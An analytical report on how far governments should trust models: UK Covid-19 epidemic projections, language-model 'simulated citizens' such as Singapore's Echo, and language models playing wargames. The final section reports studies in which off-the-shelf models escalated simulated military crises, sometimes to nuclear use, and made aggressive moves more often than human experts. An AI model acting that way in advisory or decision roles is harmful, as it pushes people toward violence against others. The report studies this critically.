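It is less clear how much Report 9 itself influenced them. The report is dated 16 March, the day the government advised people to reduce their contacts, but officials had already received earlier results. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023), Ferguson emailed a paper on the timing of such measures to a Downing Street adviser on 10 March and was extremely keen for the prime minister to see and understand it.

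The report's results show which of its conclusions depended on uncertain inputs. The table gives simulated deaths over two years for four values of R0. In the simulations, distancing and school closures start when doctors diagnose 100 critical-care cases in a week and stop when the weekly number falls to 25.

| R0 | No measures | Isolation, quarantine and distancing | The same, with schools and universities closed |
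|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 47,000 | 8,300 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 61,000 | 10,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 87,000 | 13,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000 | 16,000 |

Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths by about a third if no measures are taken, but more than doubles them under distancing with schools open. With R0 at 2.4, waiting for 400 critical-care cases a week instead of 100 before imposing the strictest package triples deaths, to 39,000. The ranking of the three policies never changes, so an official could trust it much more than any single number in the table.

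Edeling and colleagues (2021) tested many more inputs in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*. They found that the model's results were most sensitive to 19 of its 940 parameters, and that the model could magnify uncertainty in these by up to 300 per cent. Its results also fitted recorded deaths poorly, and uncertain parameters alone could not explain this. The single curves in Report 9 gave ministers little sense of how large the uncertainty was.

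The program did at least produce the numbers the team had published. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files for reproducing the report's tables. These files earned a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person reruns a study's code. This is verification, not validation, in the terms used earlier. It rules out some mistakes and misreporting, but a model with an incorrect fatality rate will still give the wrong number of deaths when someone reruns it correctly.

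The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the inquiry's finding that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. That figure also comes from a model, and counting deaths cannot confirm it. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. If infections double every five days, as the Imperial team assumed for the early spread, a week's delay multiplies them by 2.6.

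Part of the delay came from the questions the modellers chose to study. John Edmunds, a modeller who advised the government, told the inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to examine lockdowns in detail, partly because he did not know whether ministers would accept them. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the committee, made a related complaint in evidence reported by openDemocracy, saying that "we cannot make a policy-neutral model". This resembles Balci's error of solving the wrong problem, because modellers spent too little of early March on the policy that ministers adopted later that month.

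### October 2020: 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, when Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, his advisers showed a chart of possible deaths that winter. The highest curve reached about 4,000 a day, roughly four times the spring peak.

SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) was published to explain the chart and describes the assumptions behind it. Four modelling groups had done the work between 9 and 19 October to help the government update its *reasonable worst case*, a planning scenario for the worst that could realistically happen. They assumed that R started between 1.3 and 1.5 and that more indoor contact in winter raised transmission by about 10 per cent. The models included no measures beyond those in force in early October. They therefore left out the system of local restrictions introduced in the middle of the month, and the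 scenario no longer matched government policy when the public saw it.

SPI-M-O summarised the scenarios as showing around 2,000 deaths a day, and said they were not precise predictions. It recommended its six-week projections for understanding the near future. Beyond six weeks, small differences in the starting assumptions have very large effects. If each round of infection takes 6.5 days and immunity has not yet slowed the spread, an R of 1.3 multiplies daily infections by 2.3 in three weeks, while an R of 1.5 multiplies them by 3.7. After eight weeks the multiples are about 10 and 33.

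Hallett found that the government used these worst-case scenarios as part of its public justification for the lockdown. Politicians and newspapers then attacked the modellers when deaths did not reach the level shown, but the October scenario had assumed there would be no lockdown. UK deaths exceeded 1,000 a day in January 2021, but this doesn't validate the scenario either, because the more transmissible Alpha variant had spread by then and the scenario did not include it.

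The inquiry's evidence suggests the confusion went well beyond one press conference. Whitty said scenarios were "not presented as predictions, but they were often interpreted as predictions". Vallance's private notes record Johnson struggling with relative and absolute risk in June 2020 and with doubling times in July, although Vallance did not think Johnson was unusual in this. Matt Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, recalled politicians asking questions far beyond the scope of any model. Hallett recommends a short training course for ministers and officials at the start of an emergency. The course might help them understand charts, but someone would still have to decide which ones to show the public.

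The government had better evidence for acting. Early that autumn, SPI-M-O combined five models and estimated that England had 13,000 to 49,000 new infections a day, when the figure in the existing reasonable worst case was only 12,000 to 13,000 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). According to an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, the committee had warned by 14 October that hospital admissions were also exceeding the worst case and that deaths were very likely to exceed it by the end of the month. These findings covered the present and the next few weeks, the period for which the models were most reliable.

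Ministers had already passed up a chance to act on similar evidence in late September, when they considered a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown. SPI-M-O's modelling, in another paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), supported earlier findings that two weeks of strong distancing could reduce infections. Johnson had met dissenting scientists on 20 September, which was a reasonable way to test the advice. However, the Treasury told the chancellor in a briefing that a circuit breaker would be "catastrophic" for the economy, without estimating the economic effect of not having one. According to Hello Rayo's *Response from all four UK governments was 'too little, too late'*, the inquiry concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened the second lockdown or made it unnecessary.

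The government therefore gave too little weight to the models' short-range results in September and, at least in public, too much to their long-range results in October.

### Scoring a scenario that prompts action

Suppose one model projects 4,000 deaths a day if the government does nothing, and a rival model projects 1,000. The government imposes a lockdown, and deaths peak at 500 a day. Either model could have been right about what would have happened without the lockdown, and nobody can tell which from the death count. The National Hurricane Center, by contrast, can check its forecasts against what happens because they do not change a hurricane's course.

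Officials can still check parts of a scenario. They can compare the inputs, such as the fatality rate and R, with later measurements. Projections for the next three weeks are fairly easy to score, because most of the people who will fall seriously ill in that time have already caught the virus. The assumed behaviour is harder to check, but surveys and mobile-phone data show roughly how far people reduced their contacts. Modellers can also rerun the simulation with the policies the government adopted and compare the result with what happened. Officials have little reason to trust a model's projections for untried policies if it fails these tests, and those projections may be wrong even if it passes.

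SPI-M-O made scenarios easier to check in spring 2021, when England lifted its restrictions in steps. Nobody knew how much each step would increase transmission, so the committee set R to several values after each step and projected hospital admissions for each value. Ministers could see in advance how large an increase in transmission hospitals could manage. A few weeks later, admissions data showed which projection England was following. *Chapter 5* credits modelling with the advice to base each step on data instead of fixed dates, which gave ministers time to see the effect of one step before taking the next. Comparing several projections with incoming data is a better use of an uncertain model than relying on a single curve, but it works only if a government can wait between steps.

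### December 2021: Omicron

The Omicron variant left much less time. In mid-December 2021, SPI-M-O considered what would happen if England kept only its existing "Plan B" measures, such as masks and working from home. A briefing published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) gives the committee's ranges for the peak as 3,000 to 10,000 hospital admissions and 600 to 6,000 deaths a day. According to the briefing, only early, stringent action stood a chance of keeping the wave below the January 2021 level. The main uncertainties it lists include Omicron's severity, vaccine effectiveness and the speed of the booster campaign.

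Ministers kept to Plan B. A month later, Jayanetti reported in *Why is Covid modelling so controversial?* that daily admissions in England had hovered around 2,000 at the new year and had not risen sharply afterwards, and that deaths looked highly unlikely to come anywhere near 600 a day. SPI-M-O's one explicit short-range prediction, that admissions in England would reach 1,000 to 2,000 a day by the end of the year, was about right.

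Of the three episodes, this one is the closest to a fair test of a long-range scenario, because the government followed the policy that the scenario assumed. The result fell below the range, so at least one other assumption was wrong. Medley suggested that boosters and antiviral drugs might have worked better than expected, and that more patients might have received care at home. Many people also chose to see fewer friends before Christmas. He said modellers could not have predicted this, because the most common answer in a survey two weeks before Christmas was "undecided".

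Ministers turned out to be right to hold back, but one good outcome does not show that they had judged the models well. They also could not simply wait for better data, because slides from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine show that in most runs, measures introduced on 28 December came too late to make much difference. *Warwick Omicron Modelling* (Dyson and Keeling, 2021) was still comparing restrictions that would start on 28 December or 1 January. By then, the case for new restrictions based on the models was weaker than it had been two weeks earlier.

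### Did worst cases dominate?

Critics accused the modellers of systematic pessimism. *Beware the modellers bearing bad news* (spiked, 2021) argued that they seemed to produce only bad cases and worst cases, which pushed ministers towards extreme measures. It cited a Twitter exchange in which, by its account, Medley revealed that nobody had asked the teams to model a milder Omicron. The government replied in *Epidemiological modelling frequently asked questions* that the modelling SAGE considered on 16 and 20 December included a wide range of severities, up to "as severe as Delta", the previous variant. It added that policymakers may not ask for a better or worse outcome.

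The reply addresses the claim that modellers ignored a milder virus, but it does not explain why the Omicron range in the mid-December briefing started as high as 600 deaths a day. Medley told Jayanetti that the top of a range is "by design" always worse than what happens, because the worst thing for him would be ministers complaining that nobody had warned them. This is a good defence of the 6,000 deaths a day at the top of the range, but not of the figure at the bottom. Ferguson and colleagues also built some deliberate caution into Report 9, describing their assumptions about the effect of each measure as "largely conservative (i.e. pessimistic)".

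The modellers can fairly reply that the government had asked for much of this. It wanted a reasonable worst case for the winter of 2020, and SPI-M-O's groups supplied one. Hospital planners need such a scenario to know how many beds to prepare, but ministers deciding on a lockdown need a probability to apply the cost-loss rule. SPI-M-O attached none to its worst cases, so ministers could not apply the rule to them, however well they understood the models.

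Ministers also lacked an estimate of the cost of acting, which the rule requires. SPI-M-O and SAGE did not consider economic costs, and the Treasury produced no overall estimate of what a lockdown would cost. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that the unknowns were too great, especially how people would behave. Epidemic modellers faced the same unknowns but published ranges. Ministers therefore had figures for the deaths a lockdown might prevent but none for its total cost, which may have given the epidemic models more influence than their accuracy justified.

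## Governments that consult simulated citizens

Governments usually find out what people think of a plan through surveys and focus groups, which can take months. Some officials now first ask a language model to respond to the plan as various kinds of citizen. These replies are much easier to check than an epidemic scenario, because an agency can ask real people the same question. But checking every reply would remove the saving that made the simulation attractive, so errors may go unnoticed until someone pays for a real survey.

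### Echo

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has built an app called Echo for officials who write public announcements. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026, explains that an officer pastes in a draft and the app returns reactions from several AI personas, each representing a different type of Singaporean. GovTech based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups so that their replies would draw on opinions Singaporeans have expressed.

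The app reviews pictures as well as text. As an example of what can go wrong, GovTech cites a British government poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home. It showed women teaching, cleaning and looking after children, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The government withdrew it within days.

GovTech tried Echo on a sample Budget announcement, a 2 billion dollar scheme to share the cost of pay rises for lower-paid workers over three years. The persona of a small-business owner objected to costs, regulation and staffing. Another, the "critical intellectual", asked what would change after the three years. An officer can deal with the first kind of objection by explaining what support employers will get and when, but better wording will not answer the second because it is about the policy itself.

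This was more of a demonstration than a test. The personas raised different and sensible objections, but the business owner's matched what employers had said in earlier focus groups, which is expected of a persona built from such material. A proper test would record Echo's objections to a series of drafts and compare them with new focus groups' objections to the same drafts.

GovTech Singapore warns that Echo's personas do not represent public opinion and that their replies are "hypotheses, not conclusions". It wants officers to hold better focus groups without holding fewer of them. An officer who treats the replies as hypotheses needs little trust in the tool, because she can judge each objection on its merits, as the campus planners could with the ramp problem. But she has little reason to feel reassured if the personas raise no objections.

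Companies and political campaigns are interested in the same technique. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses campaigns' use of simulated focus groups, and a start-up called Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 to predict human behaviour. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) says governments will probably adopt such simulations more slowly, partly because voters can hold politicians responsible for relying on a faulty one. Most of the evidence on accuracy therefore comes from tests of market research and opinion polling, and applies to Echo only indirectly.

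### How a language model answers as someone else

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. A program tells the model to answer a question as, say, a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, then repeats this for many profiles in the proportions found in the population. The results describe groups of people and cannot be traced to real individuals.

A second method creates what researchers call a digital twin by giving the model far more information about one real person, such as an interview transcript or answers to hundreds of survey questions. This information goes into the prompt each time, and the model does not change. Echo's personas fall between these two methods, since each stands for a type of citizen but draws on what particular people said.

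The third method, fine-tuning, changes the model itself by continuing its training on records of how people answered surveys or behaved in experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes a project that fine-tuned two small models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. On studies the models had not seen, their answers matched the distribution of human responses 12 to 13 per cent better than those of GPT-4o, a much more capable general model.

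One reason may be that developers train chat models to act as helpful assistants, and most survey respondents don't act that way. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite research that found this later stage of training makes models from several families behave less like people. An official who picks the most impressive chatbot to simulate the public may therefore be making a poor choice, much as one who picked a weather model by its general reputation could have ended up with a poor model for the monsoon.

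### The 85 per cent figure

Three studies from 2024 shaped expectations of these methods. In the best known, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and had them answer the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The agents reproduced participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later, a ratio the researchers calculated separately for each agent.

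The adjustment is reasonable, because an agent can hardly be expected to match answers that people themselves would change, but it makes the figure easy to misread. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, an agent with a relative score of 85 per cent gets 68 per cent right. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, a commentary by two Singaporean researchers, reports the result as "85 per cent accuracy". An official who read that would expect 15 wrong answers in 100, but would get 32 in this example.

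Kinzinger and Hartmann give later figures for how much the interviews added. Agents already scored 0.74 with only demographic facts, compared with 0.83 with the interview alone and 0.86 with both the interview and survey answers. On economic games, in which people make choices about money, the score was 0.66.

In the second study, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used language models to predict the results of social science experiments. This is closer to what a message-writer needs, because an experiment compares people's responses to two versions of something. Models sometimes predict such effects better than human forecasters do, according to research cited in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026). But other work has found that models exaggerate the size of the effects. A model could therefore predict fairly well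 which of two wordings people will prefer, but poorly whether the difference is large enough to matter.

In the main early warning, James Bisbee and colleagues found that synthetic survey answers varied too little from person to person and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date the researchers ran it. Small changes in layout can also affect the answers. In a later experiment described by Kinzinger and Hartmann, GPT-4 chose the first option 63 per cent of the time when the options were labelled with letters and 54 per cent when they were labelled with symbols.

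### Predicting what one person will say

Much of the early evidence came from well-known surveys and experiments, whose results may have been in the models' training data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by running 19 new studies. They built a digital twin of each participant from the person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the participants and their twins the same new questions. The studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation, and the researchers registered all 164 outcomes in advance.

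The table compares the twins with simpler alternatives. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the simulated one, with the gap measured as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the simulated answer is 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
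|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive given that random answers score 0.629. Compared with the identical-prompt baseline, the 500 answers reduced the average error from 0.266 to 0.252, a skill of about 5 per cent as hurricane forecasters define it. The answers did not make the model significantly more accurate than the 14 demographic facts did, but they did help it rank people.

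Officials usually care more about the population than about any one person, and errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, but here they did so only partly. The twins' average answer typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about the error one would get from asking ten people chosen at random. A ministry might well base a decision on a simulation of 2,000 people even though it would not base one on a survey of ten.

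Kinzinger and Hartmann's results are more encouraging. They built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 questions left out of the prompt. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the figure in the American studies. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. The German twins answered questions from the same survey they were built from, where one answer often helps predict another, while the American twins were asked about new subjects. A minister who wants to predict reactions to a new policy faces a task more like the American one. The German figures are also the best of 60 combinations of model and method.

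*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, gives another reason to distrust average accuracy. Many of the models it tested had low error because their answers stayed close to what people typically say, but those answers reflected little about the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, and only for some traits.

### Predicting what a population will say

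Polling is a harder and more useful test because simulated voters can be compared with real ones on current questions. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a large experiment by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

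Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has an interest in the outcome, has published several similar tests. The pattern in its results is still informative. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, two questions pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points.

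An agency that tested such a system on familiar questions would therefore trust it too much. It would choose those questions because they have reliable answers to check against, but the simulation does well on them largely because those answers exist. The campus planners had a similar problem when they checked their simulation against a calm exit and then used it for emergencies.

Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a random sample of real people, ten times as many respondents would cut the sampling error by about two-thirds, because chance differences between people average out. Simulated respondents share the faults of one model, so adding more of them does not remove the resulting error.

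Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* checked synthetic data and real polls against the results of 14 Senate races in November 2026. On a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, the synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and same-day averages of real polls missed it by 6.4. The synthetic data's error was about 30 per cent larger, which is a skill of about −30 per cent relative to the polling average. Fourteen races on one night are a small sample, since a national swing affects them all, but the result is in line with the other tests.

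### An average that hides the opposition

Simulations can be much less accurate for subgroups than for the whole population. In the THESEUS test, the average error was 6.6 points for the whole population but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* cites an earlier test in which the overall figures on common political questions were off by no more than four points, while errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

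Suppose a community makes up a tenth of the population and 40 per cent of its members support a plan, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. Overall support is 58 per cent. A simulation that puts support at 13 per cent in the community and 63 per cent elsewhere also gives 58 per cent, so checking the total would not reveal that it underestimates the community's support by 27 points.

Too little variation in simulated answers can hide opponents even in results that aren't broken down by subgroup. In the next example, 100 people rate a proposed road charge from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

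| Rating | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly oppose | 30 | 0 |
| 2, oppose | 5 | 10 |
| 3, neutral | 10 | 60 |
| 4, support | 25 | 30 |
| 5, strongly support | 30 | 0 |
| Average rating | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Share opposed | 35% | 10% |

A minister who saw only the average would think the simulation was perfect. The simulated answers would lead her to expect mild interest in the charge and opposition from one person in ten. In fact, more than one in three would oppose it, most of them strongly and quite possibly to the point of protesting. The example is extreme, but simulated answers often vary too little. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes in the 19 American studies.

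Officials cannot safely correct for this by assuming that real opinion is always more divided than the simulation suggests, because the direction of the error depends on the system and the question. In one of the two polling tests, THESEUS pulled every party's supporters towards an even split, which understates the differences between them. For the other, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that Pew's synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. An agency would therefore have to measure the direction of the error for its own tool.

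### Fluent answers and missing error bars

A persona answers in a few clear sentences, with reasons, in the voice of a shopkeeper or a pensioner, and the answer reads equally well whether the model had plenty of relevant material or almost none. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy commentary makes this point about simulated opinion in general, which can look confident even when the underlying profiles are incomplete or out of date. Real respondents are less tidy. They may support a policy but worry about how officials will carry it out, or change their minds when an interviewer asks a second question.

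The usual margin of error for a survey of 5,000 people is about 1.4 percentage points. Anyone who applied that formula to 5,000 simulated people would be far too confident, given the average error of 6.7 points that Verasight measured. The formula accounts only for chance in choosing respondents, and a simulation's main errors have other sources.

When others repeat simulated figures, their readers may not learn that the figures are simulated. In March 2026 the American news site Axios reported findings on public trust in doctors and nurses from a company called Aaru. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* recounts that Axios presented them as the views of American adults and later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. The journalists had not noticed, or at least had not mentioned, that nobody had been interviewed. A minister who reads such a figure in a briefing is unlikely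 to realise that it is simulated.

### The crystal ball

Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that making simulations more accurate cannot be enough for policy, because part of the problem is how people use them.

Chen starts from older agent-based models, whose users learned by changing the rules. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, simulated households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. By varying how many similar neighbours each household wants, users found that even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. They could learn this without believing that the model predicted the future of any real city.

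In simulations built on language models, a program describes a situation and an agent replies in ordinary language. Chen argues that officials come to use the whole simulation in the same way, consulting it like a crystal ball. They read one answer, judge whether it is plausible, and then read another, without comparing many runs to learn which conditions matter. Because the effects of a policy can't be known in advance, officials can't satisfactorily decide whether to trust the answer, however good the model is. Chen proposes that they judge a simulation by whether it raised considerations they had missed and whether changing the conditions led to meaningfully different results.

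Echo fits Chen's description closely, since an officer pastes in a draft and reads what comes back. Its makers try to prevent the crystal-ball attitude through instruction, by insisting on hypotheses. Chen would probably doubt that instructions are enough when the design encourages that attitude. The evidence for that doubt is thin, however. Chen offers an argument rather than an experiment, and the main support is a study of people who were not using simulations to make policy. It found that they reasoned less deeply when they put questions to a language model, even if its answers were accurate.

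Chen's larger claim is too broad for simulated citizens. Many of the questions that officials would ask them have answers an agency can check. A survey can show how many people oppose a road charge today, and the public reaction a week after publication can show whether readers find a poster insulting. If a simulation got such questions right year after year, including unfamiliar ones, its record would justify trust in the same way as a hurricane model's. Current simulations don't have that record because they aren't accurate enough, which better models could fix. Chen's claim is much stronger for questions such as how a housing rule would affect displacement, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the alternatives.

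Simulations used for exploration also need to be accurate. Chen would treat differences between runs as information about what might happen. But if a model never produces the 30 people who strongly oppose a charge, an official won't find them even by running it a thousand times. Differences between runs may also come from the order of the options in a prompt. Chen accepts that exploring a simulation can create false confidence, and given the evidence about variation, this seems a serious risk.

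Despite these criticisms, an officer will still learn more from Echo if she changes one sentence of the draft at a time and runs each version several times. Objections that recur across runs are more likely to be caused by the draft than by chance, though the model may still be the cause.

### Simulated judgements of AI policy

Barnett and colleagues offer an example of limited use close to what Chen wants. They set out to compare policies to counter three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had already suggested measures against each. The 31 measures against political manipulation could be combined in more than 2 billion ways, far too many for people to assess.

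The method starts with short stories that depict the harm in the near future. A language model rewrites each story as if a given set of measures were in force. A model is then prompted to rate both versions as members of the public would, judging how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The drop in the ratings is the simulated benefit of the measures. A genetic algorithm, a type of search program, looks for better combinations of measures by repeatedly keeping the best ones and mixing them. It scores each combination on its simulated benefit, on costs estimated by experts (here the researchers themselves), and on how much real members of the public wanted the measures.

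Barnett and colleagues checked the simulated ratings against those of 109 people on 18 stories. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These correlations are much higher than those for digital twins, but the task was easier because the model had to match a story's average rating rather than one person's views. Individual raters agreed very little in the earlier data, with a reliability score of 0.07.

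The results depended heavily on the weights. When only harm reduction counted, the search selected 11 measures on average. With equal weights for harm, cost and public preference, it typically selected one. In runs that left out cost, two-thirds of the selected sets included a measure that the experts had ruled out as illegal or technically impossible. A few measures did well under many weights. Transparency from technology companies about their use of data, for instance, appeared in 69 per cent of the final sets for political manipulation. Exploratory modelling is meant to find such measures, and an official could reasonably examine this one more closely.

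A policymaker should not conclude from these ratings that a policy would work, because they measure how much better a story sounds after a model has rewritten it with the policy in place. The same model also determines how well the policy succeeds in the story. Searching through so many combinations will also tend to favour those whose benefits the model overestimates. Barnett and colleagues state that they measured perceived harm, that no policymaker has yet tried the method, and that it should "support, never replace" decision-makers. They also reject simulated opinion as starting data, so they took the measures and preferences from people. A run costs $60 to $180 and takes a couple of days, so it should be compared with an afternoon's discussion among experts rather than a trial of the policy.

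### Cheap tests and the surveys that follow

The best argument for simulated citizens is that agencies cannot test everything on real ones. Suppose an agency writes 100 messages a year, 10 of which would offend some community, and can afford to test 26 with focus groups. If it picks the 26 at random, it will catch an average of 2.6 offensive messages. Now suppose AI personas object to 6 of the 10 offensive messages and 20 of the 90 harmless ones. If the agency tests those 26 instead, it will catch 6 offensive messages, more than twice as many, even though the personas are often wrong.

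The same personas would do harm at an agency that used to test all 100 messages with focus groups and now tests only the 26 that the personas flagged, because it would publish four bad messages that it would once have caught. The focus groups would correct the personas' false alarms but never see the bad messages that the personas passed. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy commentary predicts that agencies will hold fewer interviews and focus groups as the tools improve. An agency can protect itself by also giving focus groups a few randomly chosen messages that the personas passed, and recording how often the personas missed a bad one.

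Luo and colleagues want stricter limits. They worry about accurate simulations as well as inaccurate ones, because a government could use an accurate simulation of immigrants to plan better services or more effective deportations. They therefore propose three preconditions for letting simulations inform consequential decisions.

First, officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Such a simulation should have no significant role unless its makers have validated it against what the community itself reports, compiled its data with the community's participation, and stated what it cannot capture. Otherwise, they should leave the group out and say so prominently. The errors for small groups in the polling tests strongly support this. The four messages that the personas fail to catch are also likely to offend the people whom the model portrays worst.

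However, Singapore's officials test messages partly because a sentence that reassures one community may seem dismissive to another, and an early test that left out the smaller communities would miss this. A sensible compromise is to let personas suggest questions about these communities but never to count a lack of objections as evidence. Luo and colleagues would reply that even a provisional result can become an accepted baseline once it enters the official record. That is a good reason to keep the personas' replies out of briefings, but officers can still read them.

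The second precondition is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. For Luo and colleagues, this means that community members should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and should be able to contest the interpretation as well as comment on the results. By this standard, it is not enough that focus-group members supplied the words that went into Echo. But full participation could take as long as the focus groups that Echo is supposed to prepare for, and Echo would then no longer be a quick early test. The demand seems excessive for a check on wording that real people will review anyway. It is much more reasonable when a simulation is used to decide which policies are considered at all, because the people affected can no longer ask for the rejected options by the time they are surveyed.

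Accountability, the third precondition, is the easiest to reconcile with quick testing. Luo and colleagues want a record of who commissioned a simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it, and a way for affected people to challenge its use. They also call for public reports on how developers built each simulation and where it has succeeded or failed. Labeling a figure as simulated in a briefing takes seconds and would have prevented the confusion at Axios.

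They add that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. This matters because companies that sell simulated respondents and companies that survey real people both publish accuracy tests. GovTech built Echo and also ran the Budget demonstration. A university could instead compare Echo's stored objections with transcripts of later focus groups, which would add little cost if agencies keep holding focus groups.

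## Language models in simulated international crises

Officials cannot check a simulated nuclear crisis the way an agency can check simulated citizens, by running a survey. Governments have long prepared for such events with crisis games, also called wargames. Players read a briefing and choose what their side does, umpires decide what follows, and the players choose again. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) defines wargames broadly enough to include political crises and disaster response. Some games are used to train players, and others to answer a question, such as how an adversary might respond to a blockade. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) consider the debrief essential because that is when players explain their actions.

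A language model can now play one side in a simulated crisis, advise a human player, or act as umpire. Officials deciding how far to trust the results need to ask separately whether models play as experts would, whether they play as real governments would, and whether their advice improves human decisions. A model that stands in for an adversary has to behave like that adversary, while a model that advises a player only has to help her decide better than she would have alone.

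### Government interest and use

The public record shows more testing than use. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) describes a study of AI in wargaming funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The study suggested uses ranging from transcribing speech to generating plans and adjudicating moves. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson describe crisis games they ran with AI players. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, but they write in their own names.

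Armed forces already use AI in war, but mostly to find targets and combine battlefield data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a report that US Central Command relied heavily on one such system, Maven, to get information to commanders within minutes during the war against Iran.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders who keep that promise still have to decide how far to trust a model, because it can shape the assessments and options they see without deciding anything. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O’Neill, 2022), which builds on work by the defence company QinetiQ, argues that in military command, too, insisting on human control is no longer enough, and that commanders need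 training and experience in how to trust a system.

### Models and experts in the same game

The first prominent warning came from Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had five off-the-shelf models run invented countries. All five escalated in some form, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether the models were more aggressive than people.

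Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* by giving the same game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. Each model simulated teams of six in 80 games. The players advised the US president during an imagined standoff near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. In the first move, the players recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and in the second move the players planned a response.

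| Players | Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference from the experts | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, appears closest to the experts on the first measure. But it was more likely than the other two to fire on the Chinese boats, and the first measure doesn't reflect how important that action is because it weights all actions equally. The second measure has wide margins of error, with ranges of roughly 50 to 78 per cent for the experts and 78 to 94 per cent for GPT-4o.

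The models differed more clearly from people in how they reached decisions. Their simulated players made short statements and seldom disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the moves, so a planner could not have used these simulations to learn how a cautious cabinet would act differently from a reckless one.

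The experiment's results on the question about experts are mixed and cover only models that are now old. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce better discussions. The later studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues used newer models but had no expert players.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

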